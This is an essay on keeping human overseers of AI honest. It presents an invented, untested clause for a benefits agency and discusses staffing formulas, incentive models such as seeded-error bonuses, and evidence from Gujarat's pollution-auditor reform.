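The following clause is for an invented agency whose officials decide benefit claims. A lawyer would need to adapt it to local law, and nobody has tested it.

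> 1. You may use the agency's approved AI tool to explain a term, find a regulation, or correct the spelling and grammar of reasons you have written. You do not need to report this.
> 2. You must yourself read the claim and the evidence, decide whether to approve the claim, and choose the reasons. Do not ask any AI what to decide, what is wrong with the claim, or for a summary to read instead of the evidence. If the agency gives you an AI's opinion, open it only after saving your own provisional decision.
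> 3. For every refusal, and for approvals that the system picks at random, write a sentence naming the fact that decided the case. Then confirm: "I read the evidence and reached this decision myself." The agency will keep your provisional decision, any AI opinion it gave you and your final decision until the appeal deadline, and for at least six months.
> 4. If you do not have time to check a claim, mark it "not checked" and return it. The agency will not count this against you.
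> 5. If you break paragraph 2, tell the review office within two working days. A colleague will redo the case. The agency will not discipline you, cut your pay or lower your appraisal for anything you report in time, including the use of an unapproved tool. This protection does not apply if you lie to the review office or if it had already found the case when you reported it.
> 6. If you report more than three cases in a month, the agency will review your workload and may move you to other duties on the same pay.

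The clause lists particular uses because people interpret "use AI responsibly" in whatever way suits them. It exempts spelling and grammar help from reporting for the same reason as PREreview, to avoid stigmatising people who write in a second language. The exemption also prevents trivial declarations from making the important ones harder to notice. It does mean the agency can no longer treat AI-sounding prose as evidence of a violation, but such prose was weak evidence of delegation anyway.

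The second paragraph specifies what the official must do, rather than requiring "meaningful" involvement, which regulators have struggled to define. For the same reason as ICML, it forbids officials from using summaries in place of reading, to keep the assessment human. This will annoy a quick official when 35 of a claim's 40 pages are irrelevant. If the agency concludes that summaries are worth the risk, it should provide them itself and test them for omissions.

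Recording a provisional decision before seeing the AI's answer protects the official from anchoring on it. The record also shows how often the official then changes their mind, and whether the change was an improvement. The law firm DLA Piper similarly recommends that organisations record and analyse the cases in which a person overrides an AI. The six-month minimum matches the period for which Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to keep a system's logs. For most benefit decisions, the time allowed for an appeal should determine how long the records are kept, because they are most useful to a claimant who contests the result.

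An official could ask a chatbot for the sentence about the deciding fact, so the sentence alone doesn't prove that the official reviewed the claim. But a manager can later ask the official to explain it. If an official decides 60 claims a day and each sentence takes a minute, writing one for every claim would take an hour. Writing them only for 15 refusals and a tenth of the 45 approvals would take about 20 minutes. The system should pick which approvals need a sentence only after the official has saved a provisional decision, because otherwise some officials will read only those claims carefully.

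Without the fourth paragraph, an official who runs out of time has to miss the target or make a false statement. Managers can also use returned claims to see how much work is going unchecked. Some officials will return difficult claims they had time for, so managers should look at which claims come back as well as how many.

The protection has to cover unapproved tools. Otherwise, an official who reported asking a private chatbot for a decision would also be confessing to a data breach, and would probably keep quiet. But the agency can't bind a court or a regulator, and under the GDPR it may have to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning about it. That is one reason for the short deadline. The deadline also discourages officials from waiting to see whether anyone notices, because they would lose the protection. If staff expected a new amnesty every year, they could wait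 for the next one.

An official could abuse the protection by delegating every claim and reporting each one. The sixth paragraph limits this without punishing officials for reporting, since the official keeps the same pay but may lose the duty. The threshold of three is arbitrary. If most of a team exceeds it, the problem is probably the workload, not the officials.

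## How to change workload and pay so that people do the checking

If officials may return claims marked "not checked", their manager will soon know how much checking they don't have time to do. The agency then has to give them more time or less work, because they can't do ten hours of reading in seven, whatever bonus it offers. Even officials who have enough time may gain nothing by spending it on checking, so the agency also has to look at what it pays them for.

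### When the working day is too short

A simple formula gives the number of people that a check requires:

people needed = items × honest minutes per item / paid minutes per person

Suppose ten officials must decide 600 benefit claims a day. Reading a claim and its evidence takes ten minutes, and writing the reasons that the sample clause requires takes each official about 20 minutes a day, so the total is 6,200 minutes of work. Ten officials with seven paid hours each have 4,200 minutes, enough for about 406 claims. The other 194 will be late, unread or delegated, however conscientious the officials are.

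The agency needs 6,200 / 420 = 14.8 officials, so it has to employ 15, or 18 if meetings, training and illness take up 15% of paid time. If it can't afford them, it could redesign the file so that officials can properly check a claim in seven minutes. It could also let an AI approve simple claims, disclose this and audit the approvals, or let a queue build up and tell claimants about it. If it instead sets each official a target of 60 claims a day, some of the signatures will be false.

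The time it takes to check an item properly should be measured in a trial in which careful people work without AI on an ordinary mix of cases. Existing records are a poor guide because they include cases that nobody read.

### Why paying for correct results stops working

Once people have enough time to check, employers can also pay them for getting the right answer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. Yin, Su and Li use a model to explain why in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

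An AI gives an answer to each item and is wrong with probability p. The overseer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. If the AI is wrong, the overseer catches the error with probability e, and the effort costs them e²/2. The employer pays a reward R for each correct result. The final result is correct unless the AI errs and the overseer misses it, so the overseer expects to gain

R × (1 − p + pe) − e²/2

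A little more effort increases the expected reward at a rate of Rp and the cost at a rate of e. The overseer stops where these are equal:

e = Rp

Effort only changes the result when the AI has made a mistake, which is why the reward is multiplied by p. An overseer who does nothing still collects R for every item the AI got right. To obtain an effort of 0.5, at which the overseer catches half of the errors, the employer has to pay the following:

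| AI's error rate | Reward per correct result | Errors caught per 10,000 items | Rewards paid per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 500 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 5 | 999,500 |

With an error rate of 0.1%, the employer pays about a million units for each error caught, almost all for results that would have been correct anyway. The overseer's effort amounts to only 0.125 units per item, or 250 per error caught. If an uncaught error does 10,000 units of harm, checking is well worth the overseer's effort but not what the employer pays for it.

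The employer could instead fine the overseer 500 units for each missed error. This creates the same incentive, and the fines would average only 0.25 units per item. But a single fine would be 4,000 times the cost of the effort on one item, and few people would accept those terms. Yin and colleagues rule out negative pay.

Cachon says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating people to inspect AI output "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of the research, which discloses that AI generated part of its text, says a rational employer might respond by delaying the use of better AI, using the AI alone and accepting some failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. If an employer does none of these and keeps paying the old rate, people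 may sign off on the AI's output without checking it.

Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rules have the same problem. If pay depends only on which results are correct, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proof covers bonuses for high overall accuracy, rewards for agreeing with colleagues, and spot checks on ordinary items. For a simple reward per correct result, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For the other rules, they prove only that it must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower and only triples as p falls from 10% to 0.1%.

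The proof assumes a fixed number of items, so paying by the batch can partly avoid its result. Suppose the AI errs on 0.1% of items and the employer pays a bonus of 824 units for a batch of 1,000 with no mistakes. In the same model, the overseer again chooses an effort of 0.5, but expected pay is only about 0.5 units per item. However, the employer would have to establish the right answer to all 1,000 items, and an overseer who did the agreed work would still lose the bonus 39% of the time.

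The model explains why the financial reason to check disappears. Some people may keep checking because of pride, conscience or the fear of hurting someone, which the model leaves out.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a related problem that arises even if workers adopt AI by themselves. It assumes that AI makes barely adequate work much easier and careful work only a little easier. In an invented example, careful work takes 3 units of effort and always succeeds, while minimal work takes 1 and succeeds 80% of the time. A worker will be careful only if the pay for success is at least (3 − 1) / (1 − 0.8) = 10. If AI reduces the effort to 2.8 for careful work and 0.2 for minimal work, the required pay rises to 13, although both kinds of work have become easier. The employer may then give up on careful work and offer a worse job at lower pay. In the model, workers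 sometimes adopt AI even when this leaves both them and the employer worse off.

### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to pay for catching seeded errors. On a random 5% of items, the employer makes the AI give an answer that it knows is wrong, and it pays a bonus of 10 for each one the overseer corrects. The overseer can't tell which items are seeded without checking them, so they put the same effort into every item. Their expected gain is now

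0.05 × 10 × e − e²/2

They choose an effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, as before. The expected bonus per item is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25, which does not depend on p. For 10,000 items, the employer pays about 2,500 units in bonuses whether the AI errs on 10% of them or 0.1%. At the lower error rate, rewarding correct results would cost nearly five million units. The employer also has to pay a basic wage and the cost of making the seeds.

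An ordinary spot check does not have this effect, because the AI will have been right about almost every item checked. The seeds also have to look like ordinary work. If overseers think an ordinary-looking item is only 80% as likely to be a seed as it really is, their effort falls to 0.4.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme by simulating workers who labelled survey and protein data. It reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives with about 80% less money for the survey data and 70% less for the protein data. It still did better when the workers responded to the bonus less strongly than the employer expected. But the simulated workers chose their effort by a formula, so the tests can't show how real people would respond.

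### When the overseer has another AI

The scheme relies on the employer controlling what the AI tells the overseer. In undisclosed delegation, the overseer can paste the item into a private chatbot and get an answer that the employer has not altered. If the chatbot catches a share a of the seeds at no cost, the overseer's own effort earns a bonus only on the rest. The model then gives

e = seed rate × bonus × (1 − a)

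Suppose the chatbot catches 89% of seeds, as the automated check did in Anthropic's experiment. The effort of an overseer who delegates to it falls from 0.5 to 0.05 × 10 × 0.11 = 0.055. That overseer earns about 0.45 units per item in bonuses, almost twice the 0.25 an honest colleague earns.

Raising the bonus does not solve this for long. To restore an effort of 0.5, the employer would have to raise the bonus from 10 to 91, at an expected cost of 4.3 units per item. If the chatbot caught 99% of seeds, the bonus would have to be 1,000 and the expected cost would be about 50 units. Seeding was supposed to stop this growth, but in this extension of the model it returns as the overseer's private AI becomes more accurate.

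If an employer does not control the AI, Yin and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that the AI gets wrong. When the chatbot catches only 20% of seeded errors, effort recovers to 0.4. They consider this less ideal because it distorts the mix of tasks. Such errors are also hard to find and quickly go out of date. An employer should still pay bonuses only for errors that current models miss, unless overseers work where they can't use a private AI.

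Paying people for independent answers runs into similar trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, asked 180 people to identify distorted pictures with an AI's help, under one of three pay schemes:

- 6p for each correct answer.
- 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves.
- 3p for each correct answer, plus 6p if they had chosen to solve it themselves, but only for pictures on which the AI was unsure.

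The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the combined results of people and AI. When the bonus applied to every picture, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. The experimenters could record whether someone solved a picture themselves or accepted the AI's answer. An employer can't see what is on an overseer's phone, so a bonus for unaided work would partly reward people for denying that they had used AI.

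### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on paying people to check honestly comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to choose and pay their own private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, auditors could make money only by leaving out some of the work.

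Many auditors seem to have invented their readings. At plants under the existing system, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of independent measurements. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

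The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

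False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. Plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

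Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the reform raised the average fee by only 21,000. An auditor who expected no one to recheck the readings would still have made more money by inventing them.

The plants received all the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which is some separate evidence that it helped. But that comparison is not randomised, and something else might have changed at the same time.

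Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator began using software to assign auditors at random across the state. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require somebody to double-check the auditors' work.

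| Part of the reform | Where it should carry over | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Company audits and other checks where the party being checked picks the overseer | Many officials and peer reviewers already have their cases assigned to them |
| Central payment | Checks paid for by the party being checked | An overseer's own manager may also want quick approvals |
| A fee that covers the work | All paid oversight | People may keep the money and skip the work |
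| Repeating a random sample | Any check with an answer that a second person can establish | It finds wrong answers, not delegation |
| Pay for accuracy | Checks where errors are common | Rare errors leave little to reward |

Paying for accuracy was more likely to work in Gujarat than it would be with a reliable AI. More than 40% of the independent readings there were over the limit, so repeat visits would soon expose an auditor who always reported compliance. If an AI errs on 0.1% of items and the employer rechecks a fifth of all items, only one item in 5,000 would be both wrong and rechecked.

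Paying officials more when their answers match rechecks may not stop them from delegating the work to AI. A benefits official who relays a good AI's answers will agree with most rechecks and might earn the top rate. Factory inspectors have less scope to do this, because a chatbot can't take a sample from a chimney.

### Workload caps and rotation

Gujarat already limited each audit team to 15 plants a year before the experiment, and auditors filed false reports anyway. A cap gives people time to check, but they may not use it that way if the fee doesn't cover the work and nobody looks at the result. There seems to be no randomised trial of a workload cap for people who oversee AI. The evidence for such a cap is indirect, such as the apparent drop in vigilance among Anthropic's testers during long sessions.

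A cap can also cut people's pay. The safety rater in the earlier example has a quota of 120 answers a day but can honestly rate only 80 in eight hours. At $1 an answer, rating only those 80 would cut the rater's daily pay from $120 to $80. A cap of 80 should therefore come with a rate of $1.50 an answer, which keeps daily pay at $120 but makes each rating 50% more expensive. Hourly pay would remove the reward for rushing, but a rater could still let an AI do the work and spend the time on something else.

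Rotating auditors doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. An audit firm in Gujarat could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, but the plant then chose the next firm, so a reputation for leniency still helped a firm win clients. Random assignment removes that advantage. Rotation also wastes what auditors have learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor has to learn a client's books, so assignments longer than a year may be better in that field.

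When claimants neither choose nor pay an official, rotation is more useful against fatigue and loss of skill. Airports already limit how long a screener watches X-ray images at a stretch. Prasanna Tambe, who co-directs Wharton Human AI Research, suggests taking AI away from time to time to keep people's skills sharp. Work is slower on those days, and the staffing calculation has to account for that.

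### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The sample clause requires officials to save a provisional decision before opening the AI's opinion. The best reason for this is evidence that people are bad at combining their own judgement with an AI's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who first saw an AI's candidate answers caught fewer of its mistakes. Wharton Human AI Research describes another study, by Alex Moehring and collaborators, of hundreds of professional radiologists. An AI working alone outperformed about three quarters of them, yet the radiologists who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight and didn't take into account that it was often based on the same information they had.

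Neither study tested whether recording a judgement first solves the problem, but it at least leaves the organisation with two separate answers, which it can compare or combine by a fixed rule. The AI saves no time, because the person still has to do the whole check. If a claim takes ten minutes to read, the agency still needs its 15 officials. Recording a judgement first also protects people only from the influence of the AI that the employer provides, because an official can get the provisional decision from another chatbot.

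### Feedback on missed errors

Overseers who never hear about the errors they missed may conclude that there are none. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people who overrate an AI reduce their own effort too far. In this model, a better AI can make the combined results worse, and correcting people's beliefs helps. The closest real-world example is the immediate feedback that airport screeners receive on fake weapons. Airports introduced the feedback and the fake weapons together, so the separate effect of the feedback is unclear.

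Feedback on an AI's error rate can also reduce effort. In the contracting model, with a reward of 50 and an AI that errs on 1% of items, an overseer who knows the error rate chooses an effort of 0.5. An overseer who believes the rate is 0.1% chooses 0.05, so accurate feedback makes them check ten times as hard. But one who believes it is 2% chooses 1, and accurate feedback halves their effort. Qi and Wang similarly find that correcting people who underrate an AI does not always increase a firm's profit.

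Most of the work in giving overseers feedback is finding the errors they missed, since somebody has to redo cases or plant mistakes with known answers. Overseers who secretly delegate to AI may respond to news of a missed error only by trying a different chatbot.

### Giving people fewer and harder items

Moehring suggests automating the decisions on which an AI is very confident and sending people the rest. This reduces both the workload and the contracting problem. Suppose an AI errs on 100 of 10,000 items, and 80 of those errors are among the 1,000 items on which it is least confident. If people check only those 1,000, their workload falls by 90%, and the AI is wrong on 8% of the items they check instead of 1%. In the contracting model, the reward needed for an effort of 0.5 then falls from 50 to 6.25. Private chatbots may also be less accurate on these items, which would make delegation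 less attractive.

The arrangement depends on the AI being unsure about the items it gets wrong, and its overall accuracy does not measure that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A benefits agency would want much higher reliability, but if those shares applied to its 600 daily claims, the first system would require people to review about 58 more claims a day than the second, well over one official's daily work.

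The other 20 errors are among the 9,000 items that nobody reads. A random sample of 300 of those items would contain fewer than one error on average, so audits would seldom find them. The agency should automate these decisions only if someone can correct the mistakes later without serious harm.
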